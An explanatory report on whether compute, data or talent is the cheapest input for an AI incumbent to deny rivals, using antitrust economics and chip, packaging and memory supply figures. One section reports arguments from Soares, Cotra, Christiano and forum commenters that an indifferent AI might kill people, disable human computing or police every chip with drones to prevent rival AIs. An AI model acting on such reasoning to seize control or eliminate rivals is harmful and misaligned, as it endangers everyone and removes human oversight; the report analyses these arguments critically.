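# Which input to AI an incumbent could foreclose most cheaply: compute, data or talent

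## The inputs to frontier AI and why an incumbent might deny them

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its day. Making one takes computing power (compute), data, and people with the skill to turn the two into a working system. Anyone who already runs frontier AI could try to protect their position by keeping one of these inputs from would-be competitors. Compute is the usual candidate because it depends on specialised chips housed in large buildings, whereas anyone can copy a text file and a researcher can change jobs. Compute may well be the right answer, but even a vital input can be too expensive to deny, and denying an input achieves little if competitors can easily replace it. It therefore helps to begin with what each input does.

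### How compute, data and talent make a model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers first set these in a long stage known as pre-training. Software splits an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model has a broad command of language, facts and computer code.

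The size of the job is easy to estimate. For a standard design, training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the total number of operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Take a made-up model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text. It needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take some 475 years over that. Ten thousand such chips would take about seventeen days, provided that someone knows how to keep ten thousand chips busy on a single calculation while some of them break down. So even pre-training, which looks like a matter of chips and text, needs talent.

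The formula also ties data to compute, because doubling the text without shrinking the model doubles the compute required. A developer with half the chips can build a smaller model, use less text, or wait twice as long.

A model fresh from pre-training continues whatever text it receives and does not dependably do what a user asks. To change that in later training, people write examples of good answers and rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the parameters towards what the raters preferred. Software can do the grading where a task has a checkable result, such as a program that must pass its tests. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) treats the most straightforward route to AI that would transform the world as an ambitious version of this training, in which a single model learns from human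 feedback on a wide range of difficult tasks, including software development and novel-writing.

At this stage, data consists of feedback and tasks. Developers need far less of it than the bulk text used in pre-training, most of which is ordinary, but each item can require an expert's time. The model also has to attempt the tasks, often many times, and every attempt uses compute. Successful attempts then become training data, so a developer can turn compute into data, up to a point.

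Experiments use another share of the chips. Researchers try ideas on small models before they risk a large run, and they discard most of what they try. They learn which mixture of text works, which settings keep a run from failing, and which results on a small model will hold on a large one. Some of this know-how ends up in documents and code, but much of it stays in people's heads. Researchers without chips cannot test their ideas, whereas chips are still useful to a team without experienced researchers because it can follow published recipes.

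Running the finished model also takes compute, about two operations per parameter for each token. The made-up model above would need, in principle, half a second of one chip's time to produce a thousand tokens, but serving millions of users takes a lot of compute in total. Running the model brings in revenue, and its answers can also become training data for its owner or for somebody else.

Compute is therefore used at every stage, while data matters mainly in training, and talent mainly in experiments and in keeping large training runs going. This makes compute an attractive input to deny to rivals. It also makes chips valuable, so an incumbent would have to pay a lot to buy them up or give up a lot of revenue by refusing to sell them.

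### Incumbents and rivals

In this report, the incumbent is whoever already operates frontier AI and wants to keep others from building a competitor. A rival is a human-led project that is trying to build one. Input foreclosure, a term from the economics of competition, means denying a rival something it needs for production, or letting the rival have it only on worse terms. For example, an incumbent forecloses an input if it makes its rival pay double for chips or wait an extra year for them.

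Several quite different parties could be the incumbent:

- An AI developer, meaning a company that trains frontier models and sells access to them.
- A chip or cloud supplier that runs frontier AI of its own while selling computing power to other developers.
- A state that operates frontier AI, directly or through companies under its control, and can write export and visa rules.
- A group of AI systems that act for themselves, outside human control, a case that so far exists mostly in argument.

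Incumbents do not all have the same powers, and AI systems that still relied on people to make their chips would find it hard to ration those chips.

### Why an incumbent would bother

Companies and states have ordinary reasons to want fewer competitors. They like profit, and they fear falling behind. For AI systems the motive is more speculative, and the people who have argued about it most carefully were asking a grimmer question than who gets the chips. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, took up that question in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He assumes a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, that is wholly indifferent to them. His main argument is about resources: such an AI could use the energy in living things and in the Sun. He then adds an independent argument about competition, which comes to this:

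1. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another if nobody stops them.
2. People by themselves may be no match for a superintelligence, but the next one they build could be a real problem for it.
3. Getting rid of people is probably easier than building everything so that it withstands whatever they produce next.

Soares concludes from these premises that the AI would deal with the problem early, by killing everyone. His argument depends mostly on a comparison of costs, and he doesn't quantify either side.

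In a footnote, Soares considers the obvious alternative to eliminating people, which is to let them live and watch them. He thinks this would be much harder, because the monitoring would have to reach everywhere and catch every attempt to build a competing superintelligence, while the people under it did their best to subvert it. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" he asks. His point about subversion is a good one, and it applies to any incumbent that tries to control anything. But the footnote leaves out a narrower option, in which an incumbent controls one indispensable input and watches only that. This could be a much smaller job, or it could fail because the input turned out to be replaceable.

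Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote the leading reply under *But why would the AI kill us?*, and complained that it lacked numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. He thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humanity well below one in a billion. He noted that a trillionth of humanity's own income is about $100 a year. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%, partly because weak AI systems might struggle to make sure that people were no threat without killing them.

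Another participant in the thread described the policing more concretely, saying that several superintelligent guards per person would use little more energy than the people's own bodies. The guards could also serve as support staff for the human habitat and run its technical infrastructure. A rough calculation supports this for an incumbent with enough energy. Eight billion people at 100 watts each use 8 × 10¹¹ watts. If the guards used the same amount, they would take about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output of roughly 4 × 10²⁶ watts, or a tenth of that share if they ran on a tenth of a body's power. For an AI confined to Earth, the share would be significant, because 8 × 10¹¹ watts is 4% of the roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts that humanity uses.

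In the discussion under Cotra's essay, one reader asked why a godlike AI would bother to take over from humans, whom the reader likened to ants. Cotra answered that an AI that powerful might well leave Earth alone, since it would give up little by doing so. By takeover she meant what AI systems would do earlier, while people could still destroy the data centers they ran on. Another participant objected that people might build a second AI that broke loose and threatened the first. This participant guessed that the first AI would therefore want to neutralise humanity's computing capacity, which would be a form of input foreclosure aimed at compute.

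The objection drew two answers. According to one, an AI with far more compute than Earth could supply would have no need to stop people building computers, because it could easily defeat anything they trained with so little compute. The other proposed small drone police, several to a person, that would restrain dangerous actions and put controls into every computer and robot, using a tiny fraction of the Solar System's resources. People could otherwise live richly and as they liked. The answers differ more than they seem to, because the first lets the incumbent ignore what people do with their chips, while the second has it supervise every chip and justifies this by how few resources it would take.

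The participant who had raised the objection was not satisfied. They accepted that an army of a billion soldiers would hardly notice an army of a hundred, but thought it less clear that an AI with a trillion times as much compute could disregard a smaller AI as easily. They also thought it unclear whether the drones would hold for as long as life could last in the universe, which they put at 10³⁶ years. In that time, some untaught genius might work out the basics of AI in his head, pass them on, and find somewhere to compute that the drones had missed. Talent and hidden hardware would then be the gaps in the drones' control. Nine days later, the same participant added what is probably the best rejoinder in either thread: the argument holds even if the second AI is not a mortal danger, as long as living with the threat would be notably worse for the first AI than killing everyone. Both downsides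 could be minute.

This is logically right, because an agent that cares only about its resources will take whichever option leaves it with more, however small the difference. But Christiano had already pointed out that even a slight preference about whether people live will outweigh a difference this small. Soares answers that his post concerns an AI with no such preference at all, and that giving an AI even a little concern for people is almost as hard as the whole problem of making AI safe. So the rejoinder holds for a perfectly indifferent AI but is easily overturned for any other. It barely applies to a company or a government, which has plenty of reasons not to kill its competitors.

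Commenters on *But why would the AI kill us?* also disagreed over whether a late rival could catch up. One doubted it, because a superintelligence would be much better than people at building the next superintelligence, and would have more to fear from its own successors. Someone replied that it could face both threats at once. The first commenter conceded this only if AI shoots past human ability and then levels off, giving later arrivals time to draw near. Otherwise, the commenter thought, the danger from human-built competitors comes during the transition, before any AI is fully dominant. Cotra's answer about the ants and Christiano's remark about weak AI systems point to the same period, when an incumbent has the most to fear from a rival and the fewest resources to guard against one.

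Another commenter in that thread asked why the AI would not destroy human technology and leave the people, since eight billion people without technology could not build a superintelligence. The commenter acknowledged that most people would die without global supply chains. Foreclosure on that scale is hardly gentler than what Soares describes. Denying a single input would do less damage, if that were enough to stop people from building a superintelligence.

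Eliezer Yudkowsky's later essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* explains why the economics of trade does not guarantee that an incumbent will sell inputs rather than withhold them. Comparative advantage means that two parties can both gain when each specialises in what it does relatively well, even if one is better at everything. But the weaker party may still make worse use of a resource than the stronger one would. Horses had a comparative advantage in something, but feeding them was not always worthwhile. Similarly, an incumbent that can do more with a chip than its rival can has a reason to keep the chip even if it does not fear competition, so it gives up less by refusing to sell.

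None of this establishes that any incumbent, human or otherwise, would restrict inputs. An incumbent far enough ahead can ignore what people build, and one that is indifferent enough might destroy those people. Restricting the inputs they can build with falls between these two options, and its appeal depends on the resources it would take.

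## What makes an input cheap to foreclose

The relevant cost of foreclosure is the net cost, which is what the incumbent pays to deny an input to rivals minus the value it gets from using or reselling what it took. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on chips to keep them from a rival. If it gets $950 million of value from running its own models on them, the net cost is $50 million. If it instead leaves the chips in a warehouse for a year and then sells them for $600 million, the net cost is $400 million.

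Even a small net cost is wasted if the rival hardly notices. Suppose the purchase held the rival up for five months. Each month of delay then cost $10 million with the chips at work, or $80 million with the chips in the warehouse. From here on, an input is cheap to foreclose if this figure is low:

cost per month of delay = (what the incumbent spends or gives up − the value of what it took) ÷ months of delay

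Several kinds of expense count as spending or giving something up:

- Payments to suppliers, including any premium for turning the rival away. An incumbent that makes the input itself gives up the profit on the sales it refuses.
- Idle stock, which ties up money and needs storage. Chips also lose value as better ones appear, so the incumbent gets less back when it sells.
- Enforcement, meaning the inspectors, investigators and lawyers who look for leaks and close them.
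- Legal risk, which is roughly the chance of losing in court times what the loss would cost.
- Retaliation by anyone who can withhold something in return. After the United States restricted chip exports, China put export controls of its own on raw materials for chipmaking, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

Purchases that the incumbent would have made anyway add nothing to the cost of foreclosure, but they may still delay a rival by leaving it short of chips, even if that was not why the incumbent bought them.

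### Buying for one's own use

Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, describe a range of ways a buyer can deny goods to others. At one end is the ordinary purchase, where a buyer takes some units and everyone else has to do without them. At the other is what they call a naked exclusionary right, where the buyer pays a supplier not to sell to its competitors and takes no goods. Their example is Alcoa, the only aluminium maker in the United States in the early twentieth century, which reportedly paid power companies to promise not to supply other aluminium producers, without buying any electricity from them. The whole price of a naked right is a net cost, while an ordinary purchase can have almost no net cost because the buyer can use or resell the goods.

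An ordinary purchase can also leave rivals no worse off, as Krattenmaker and Salop concede to critics of the older court decisions. Suppose a company that used to buy a tenth of all chips on the open market signs an exclusive deal with a supplier that makes a tenth of them. The open market loses a tenth of its supply but also a tenth of its demand, so the price need not change. Rivals suffer only if the incumbent takes more off the market than it used to.

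Krattenmaker and Salop measure the damage with a net foreclosure rate, the share of the capacity once open to rivals that no longer is. In their example, a manufacturer with 10% of shoe sales takes over a chain with 30% of shoe retailing capacity and shuts other manufacturers out. Those manufacturers used to have access to 90% of the capacity and have now lost 20 points of it, or 22%. The arithmetic is the same for an AI company that raises its share of a year's chips from 10% to 30%. If nobody can make more chips, and if buyers cut their purchases by 1% for each 1% on the price, their rule says that the price goes up by 22%. A rival that spends half its budget on chips would see its costs rise by 11%. (The rule is exact only for small cuts. For one this size, the price would rise by about 29%.)

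An incumbent can buy up chips to keep them from a rival at very little cost if it can use them all itself. If it won't need them until next year, it can order early. At 10% interest, placing a $1 billion order six months ahead costs $50 million, plus whatever value the chips lose in the meantime. This works only while supply is tight. If chipmakers can add capacity within the six months, the rival faces only a short delay and a slightly higher price.

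Overbuying also raises the price the overbuyer pays. Krattenmaker and Salop think the overbuyer can still gain if it needs less of the input than its rivals do, makes some of the input itself, or has a long-term contract that protects it from the increase. So an incumbent with an old supply contract is much better placed to foreclose rivals this way than one that pays the current market price.

Buying for one's own use is also the safest course legally, at least in the United States. Krattenmaker and Salop knew of no court that had condemned a purchase merely because the buyer used up units that others wanted. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* applies later case law to compute. In a case against Facebook, a court set a demanding test for when a monopolist's refusal to deal with a rival is illegal. The refusal is illegal only if the monopolist ended earlier voluntary dealings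 while still selling the same product to similar customers, and gave up short-term profit in a way that only a wish to suppress competition could explain.

Slawson argues that a dominant cloud company with compute to spare would struggle to defend cutting off every AI developer but one. If it moved the developers' compute to its own AI division and got a substantially better model, it could easily defend itself. Slawson's hard case is a company that takes the compute for itself and gains almost nothing from it. Even this company could probably defend itself, because improving its own model is a conceivable reason. An enforcer might notice compute going into a model whose performance had long since levelled off, but only if the company published its results. An incumbent can therefore pass off a good deal of foreclosure as ordinary growth.

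### Why raising a rival's costs can pay

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways of hurting a competitor. With predatory pricing, a firm charges so little that its competitors lose money and give up, and it hopes to raise prices afterwards. A large predator loses money faster than its smaller victim, for profits that may never come. Raising a rival's costs brings a quicker return. The rival cuts its output, and the predator can raise its price or take market share immediately, whether or not the rival ever leaves. Some methods cost next to nothing, and the paper gives the example of a mandatory product standard that keeps rivals out and that the dominant firm already meets. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) applies a general model of this kind to the overbuying of inputs and to vertical integration, where a firm merges with its supplier or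 customer.

In Salop and Scheffman's model, raising rivals' costs is profitable if, at the dominant firm's current output, the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost does. How far the price rises depends on what rivals now pay to make one more unit and on how readily customers cut back. The dominant firm may therefore accept higher costs if its rivals' costs go up by enough. Salop and Scheffman cite Oliver Williamson's analysis of an industry-wide wage contract, which hurt small firms that relied on labour more than large firms that relied on machines. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, count Williamson's 1968 article among the earliest examples of the strategy and describe it as being about higher wages for key personnel. In AI, an incumbent could bid up researchers' pay, which would raise its own costs but hurt a rival with fewer chips per researcher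 more.

The cost of training an AI model is largely fixed, meaning it does not depend on how many customers the model later serves. Krattenmaker and Salop argue that raising established rivals' fixed costs does not let the incumbent charge more, since prices in the short run follow the cost of serving one more customer. A newcomer has not spent anything yet, so every cost counts in its decision to enter. Denying training inputs should therefore do more against a project that has yet to train its model than against one that already sells it. An incumbent such as a state or a group of AI systems may simply want no competitor and not care about prices at all, in which case it only has to decide whether the delay is worth the money.

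Krattenmaker and Salop describe four ways an incumbent can use suppliers to raise its rivals' costs. It can tie up the cheapest suppliers, which leaves rivals with more expensive ones. It can take so much of the supply that rivals bid up the price of the rest. It can organise its suppliers to charge rivals more. Or it can leave so few suppliers free that they can raise prices without its help, which Krattenmaker and Salop call the Frankenstein Monster. In their extreme example, a manufacturer signs exclusive contracts with every retailer but one, and the last retailer, which the manufacturer pays nothing, can then charge the manufacturer's rivals a monopoly price.

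A rival can respond by offering the suppliers more. The usual reason to think it would be outbid comes from a 1982 paper on pre-emptive patenting by Richard Gilbert and David Newbery. A monopolist would lose more from a competitor's entry than the competitor would gain, because competition shrinks total profit. Suppose the monopolist earns 100 alone, and each firm would earn 40 if a competitor entered. The monopolist would pay up to 60 for a patent that keeps the competitor out, while the competitor would pay up to 40 for the patent to get in. The monopolist might then buy the patent and never use it.

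Krattenmaker and Salop make the same point about inputs. In their example, exclusion raises the incumbent's profit from 100 to 200 and cuts its rivals' profit from 75 to 25, so the incumbent can bid up to 100 and the rivals only up to 50. Consumers lose another 75, which brings the total losses above the incumbent's gain, but they are too scattered to join the bidding.

The incumbent cannot always outbid its rivals. Krattenmaker and Salop make an exception for rivals that are far more efficient than the incumbent, and for industries that already charge as much as a monopoly would. A rival backed by a government or a determined investor might also bid more than it ever expects to earn. Krattenmaker and Salop also note that firms cannot compete at all without some inputs. An airline that cannot get a gate at an airport has to leave that market, so it would pay up to the full value of its future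 profits there for one. Denying rivals an indispensable input is therefore effective but expensive, because the incumbent has to outbid them for it.

### Suppliers want to be paid

Lawyers and economists of the Chicago school, of whom Robert Bork is the best known, doubted that foreclosure made much sense. A supplier loses money when it turns a customer away, so it will refuse to sell only if somebody makes up the loss.

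The objection is strongest when the incumbent is the supplier. Suppose it could earn 70 by selling chips to a rival, which would use them to earn 100 in the market for AI services. (Numbers here without a named source are illustrative.) If the incumbent refuses the sale, it is certain to lose the 70, so refusal pays only if its own AI business captures more than 70 of the rival's 100. That is hard to do, because some of the rival's customers will go to a third developer and some will go without. The rival may also find chips elsewhere. If there is a one-in-five chance of that, an incumbent that would otherwise capture 80 can expect only 64, which is less than the 70 from the sale, so it should sell. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson (2026) formally models the same trade-off for companies that sell access to AI models.

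Refusing to sell is cheap in a shortage, because the incumbent can sell the same chips to someone else. Suppose another customer, in an unrelated business, is waiting and will pay enough for them to earn the incumbent 65. Turning the rival away then costs only 5, and refusal pays if the incumbent recaptures a little over 5% of the 100.

Krattenmaker and Salop answer the objection in much the same way, using invented figures for a real dispute. Broadway-Hale, a department store, was accused of getting appliance makers to boycott its neighbour, Klor's. In their example, a manufacturer gets $200 for each appliance it sells to Klor's. It could export the appliance for $190 less $5 for transport, so it would lose $15 by switching. Klor's would have to pay $50 more to buy elsewhere, so it would offer up to $50 extra to keep its supplier. Broadway-Hale must therefore pay the manufacturer $65 per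 appliance, or $650 for the ten that Klor's normally buys. If Broadway-Hale sells 90 appliances and can now charge $45 more for each, it takes in another $4,050 and gains $3,400 after the payment. If it sells only ten, it takes in another $450 and loses $200. So foreclosure works best for a large incumbent whose rival is small and whose suppliers have plenty of other customers.

Suppliers may still hold out for more. A supplier that expects the foreclosure to succeed also expects the price of the remaining goods to rise, and it will want a share of the increase. Krattenmaker and Salop put the expected price at $225. The manufacturer could then export for $185 or sell at $225, so it asks for the $40 difference instead of $15. The more of the supply an incumbent has already bought, the more it has to pay for the rest.

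The literature on "naked exclusion" describes the reverse case. Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley argued in 1991 that an incumbent may be able to exclude a rival for almost nothing by signing customers to exclusive contracts. A newcomer needs a minimum number of customers to cover its fixed costs. A customer who expects the others to sign therefore expects no newcomer to enter, and has no reason to refuse. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected the argument in 2000, showing that exclusion need not depend on the customers' failure to coordinate, as long as the incumbent can offer them different terms or approach them one by one.

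The same logic applies to suppliers if the rival needs several of them. Suppose ten companies rent out compute, and a rival needs at least six of them to train its model. Each of the six would earn 10 from the job, and the incumbent values exclusion at 60. The incumbent cannot afford the 100 it would take to compensate all ten, but it needs to sign only five. It visits them in turn. If only five were left and it needed all five, each could demand its full 10, and the incumbent would still gain by paying 50. Because every company knows this, the first one it visits expects the incumbent to sign five others if it refuses, so it accepts a token payment. The next one reasons in the same way. The incumbent can therefore exclude the rival for almost nothing, because the companies know it would pay 50 if it had to.

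A supplier who refuses the incumbent gets a better price only if the rival can make do with the supply that is left. This condition may matter most for talent, since a researcher who turns down the incumbent is valuable to a rival laboratory that is already running but of no use to one that never finds enough researchers to open.

### When the rival can use something else

While the incumbent withholds an input, the rival looks for ways to do without it. How much losing the input hurts depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far a producer shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. At zero, the producer uses inputs in fixed proportions, as with left and right shoes. At 1, a 10% rise in the relative price of chips leads the developer to use about 10% fewer of them relative to other inputs, and at 2, about 20% fewer.

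Economists often work with a cost function in which this number is constant. Take a developer that spends half its budget on chips and half on everything else, and keep the price of everything else fixed. If chips now cost *p* times as much as before and the elasticity is *s*, the cost of building the same model is multiplied by

*c* = [½ × *p*^(1 − *s*) + ½]^(1 / (1 − *s*))

At an elasticity of exactly 1, where the formula would divide by zero, *c* is the square root of *p*. The table shows the factor by which a rival's total cost rises when an incumbent makes chips ten times as expensive for that rival. It includes a developer that spends 80% of its budget on chips, because Slawson quotes the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as saying that many AI companies spend more than 80% of their capital on compute. All the results are illustrations.

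| Elasticity of substitution | Chips ten times dearer, half the budget | No chips at all, half the budget | Chips ten times dearer, 80% of the budget | No chips at all, 80% of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | cannot build | 8.2 | cannot build |
| 1 | 3.2 | cannot build | 6.3 | cannot build |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

Denying a rival all access to an input stops it only if the elasticity of substitution is 1 or less. If chips are half the rival's budget and the elasticity is 2, losing them only doubles its costs, because it can make up for them by using four times as much of everything else. The rival's costs without chips climb as the elasticity falls towards 1, so the cutoff is not abrupt. At 1.1, the rival could in theory carry on without chips, but its costs would be about a thousand times higher.

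Training a neural network requires some computing power, so an elasticity of 2 cannot hold all the way down to zero chips. It could be realistic over a narrower range, or if "chips" means only the newest ones and "everything else" includes old chips, better algorithms and access to other people's models. Researchers who have tried to measure the elasticity between compute and research labour disagree about whether it is above or below 1.

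A rival with a capped monthly budget takes longer to finish a project when its costs rise. Suppose a project would have taken a year, with chips making up half the budget, and chips become ten times as expensive. If the elasticity of substitution between chips and other inputs is 0, the project takes 66 months, a delay of 54. The delay is about 26 months at an elasticity of 1 and about 10 at 2. If the incumbent's net cost is $1 billion in each case, it pays about $19 million per month of delay at 0, $39 million at 1 and $102 million at 2, so substitution alone can make each month of delay more than five times as expensive.

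### Four criteria, and the case for compute

The cost per month of delay points to four things to look at in any input:

- Concentration: how many suppliers the incumbent must pay, persuade or control.
- Substitutability: how much of the lost input the rival can replace, which largely decides the length of the delay.
- Visibility: how easily the incumbent can see the input reaching the rival anyway. A leak that it misses shortens the delay, and looking for leaks costs money.
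- Cost of control: everything else the incumbent spends or gives up, from premiums and idle stock to lawsuits and retaliation, less the value of what it can use itself.

Sastry and colleagues make the best-known case for compute as the input to control, and they have a list of four as well. They argue that large-scale computing is detectable, because it takes thousands of chips in big buildings that draw a lot of power. It is excludable, because whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published paper. It is quantifiable, because people can count chips and measure their speed. And it comes from a concentrated supply chain. They rate the other inputs on the same properties, treating algorithms as an input of their own:

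| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Sastry and colleagues based the ratings on their own judgement, not on measurements. They wanted to show how governments and other legitimate authorities could oversee AI, rather than how an incumbent could foreclose an input. Concentration appears on both lists. Detectability and quantifiability together come close to what visibility means here. Excludability covers part of the cost of control, since it concerns whether an incumbent can keep others out, but it doesn't cover what the incumbent must pay to hold the chips itself. Talent gets a low mark because nobody can count it properly, yet an incumbent can hire a researcher without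 measuring her ability precisely.

Sastry and colleagues don't include substitutability in their list, though they argue separately that compute is singularly important to frontier models. They point out that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, and that more compute has reliably produced more capable models. This is strong evidence that developers want compute, but weaker evidence about what they would do without it, because most of them were able to buy it and spent freely on it.

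Controls on compute have several weak points, most of them forms of substitution or leakage. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, and some dangerous specialised models need little to begin with. Developers might learn to spread training over many data centers, or hide a data center underground. Controls also give their targets a reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply chain.

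The common view that an incumbent would go for compute can then be written as four premises, each of which could turn out to be false:

1. A rival cannot build frontier AI without a great deal of compute, and cannot make up for most of what it loses with data, talent or existing models.
2. So few companies supply advanced chips and the equipment to make them that an incumbent has to deal with only a handful.
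3. Chips and data centers are conspicuous enough for the incumbent to spot diversion in time to stop it.
4. A month of delay costs the incumbent less through compute than it would through data or talent.

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is concentrated, conspicuous and important, but they don't compare what it would cost an incumbent to deny each input to a rival. Compute might not be the cheapest to deny, even if they are right about chips. If a rival has no substitute for chips, it will offer nearly everything it has for them, like the airline without a gate.

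## How concentrated the supply of chips, data and researchers is

An incumbent's ability to keep chips from a rival, even one willing to pay almost any price, depends on how many suppliers would have to refuse the rival before it ran short, and on how long it would then have to wait for new supply. This section uses "concentration" to cover both.

Suppose *n* suppliers have capacities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, from the largest down to *q*ₙ, and the rival needs an amount *r*. The blocking number is the smallest *k* for which

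*q*ₖ₊₁ + … + *q*ₙ < *r*

One measure of concentration is the smallest number of suppliers whose refusal to sell would leave a rival with less than it needs. If three companies make 50%, 30% and 20% of a part, the two largest can shut out a rival that needs a quarter of the total. A rival that needs only a twentieth can buy it from any of them, so all three must refuse. Small projects are therefore harder to shut out than large ones, which makes it harder for an incumbent to stop newcomers early.

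An incumbent can restrict the supply of a product with several indispensable parts, such as AI chips, by targeting the part that takes the fewest suppliers to block. If one source can replace another, as with most text, the incumbent has to block nearly all of them.

A low blocking number means the incumbent needs fewer deals, but each deal may cost more, and a supplier may refuse. A sole supplier may prefer the rival's money, or may not want to end up with a single powerful customer. The supplier can also demand most of what the incumbent stands to gain, because the plan cannot go ahead without it. The compute companies in the earlier example settled for token payments only because the incumbent didn't need any particular one of them.

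Competition authorities can also make it hard for an incumbent to buy control of a highly concentrated input. In 2020 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, announced a $40 billion purchase of Arm, whose chip architecture many of Nvidia's competitors use. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* reports that authorities in several countries feared Nvidia would restrict those competitors' access to the architecture, and that Nvidia and the seller abandoned the deal in February 2022.

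### From lithography machines to finished chips

Chipmaking starts with lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers, the silicon discs that are later cut into chips. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. An incumbent would therefore need to control supply from only one company to block access to these machines. A second supplier is unlikely to appear soon. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature.

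ASML sells its machines to chip factories, which could keep running the ones they already own. If ASML stopped selling new machines, the world would go on making about as many chips as it does now. This would hurt a rival that hoped to build its own factory much more than one that rents computing power.

The best public estimates for the next steps come from the research group Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that a modern AI chip needs three main components: a logic die, which does the calculating; high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds it data; and advanced packaging, which joins the two.

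Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, does about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. Even so, an incumbent might struggle to block a rival there, because a chip designer short of wafers could outbid a phone maker. The four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of advanced logic output in 2025, and much of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment.

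Manufacturers other than TSMC make about a tenth of advanced wafers, which was almost enough for the whole AI industry in 2025, at least on paper. Epoch AI puts total supply at 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers over the period that fed that year's chips. A tenth of that is some 330,000 wafers, while the four designers used about 400,000. But engineers would have to rework a design made for TSMC's process before another company could manufacture it, and the result might be worse. The blocking number is therefore one for a designer in a hurry, though it may be two or three for a designer that can wait. The slack is also likely to shrink, because Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, moves to a newer process and AI will take a larger share of the most advanced wafers.

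Packaging offers fewer alternatives. The leading method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), sets the logic die and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, TSMC essentially controls this capacity as well. Almost all of it goes into AI, so there are hardly any phone makers to outbid. Epoch AI's estimates of the four designers' share in 2025 range from 80–85% to over 90%, depending on the analysis.

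Industry analysts estimate that TSMC's packaging capacity grew at least fourfold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses these estimates because TSMC doesn't publish its own figures. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, but it had eased by the end of 2025 without a second supplier. The blocking number stayed at one throughout, so it is little help in predicting how long a shortage will last.

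Even a customer with manufacturing capacity available to it has to wait for chips. TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship, and the dies are packaged about 8 weeks before shipping. Installing the chips in a data center takes further weeks or months.

### The memory shortage

Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix took 50% of the revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) To cut off a rival, an incumbent would have to stop all three from supplying it, or just SK Hynix and Samsung if the rival is so large that Micron alone couldn't meet its needs.

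Market shares change quickly. One quarter earlier, SK Hynix had 58% and Samsung 21%. The investment bank Bernstein then estimated from Korean export statistics that Samsung had overtaken SK Hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of sales against $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). SK Hynix had struggled to get customers to approve its newest memory. An incumbent that signed an exclusive contract with the market leader in spring could have been tied to the second-largest supplier by autumn.

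HBM consists of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and draws on the same factory capacity. The DRAM market is only slightly less concentrated than the HBM market. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 38% of DRAM revenue, SK Hynix 29%, Micron 21% and China's CXMT 9%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

Memory makers have colluded before. The OECD describes a cartel of at least ten manufacturers, including all three of today's HBM makers, that fixed DRAM prices between 1998 and 2002. The United States fined Samsung $300 million and Hynix $185 million, and some Samsung executives went to prison. Micron escaped a European fine by informing on the others. Three companies should find it easier to agree than ten did, but any of them could still defect, and a joint refusal to supply a rival would invite the same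 kind of investigation.

In late 2026, though, a newcomer with no existing supply contract can fail to get HBM even if no incumbent has made an agreement to shut it out. In May, Epoch AI described all three HBM makers as effectively sold out, and reported that large customers had offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the ASML machines.

Memory suppliers expect the shortage to last. In October, SK Hynix warned that it could persist through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Samsung also expects shortages to continue for years, because complex manufacturing limits how quickly new capacity can start (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*). Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* reports that Micron's chief executive expects supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028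 than in 2026, and that SK Hynix's chairman expects building enough wafer capacity to take at least four to five years, with production some 20% behind demand until at least 2030.

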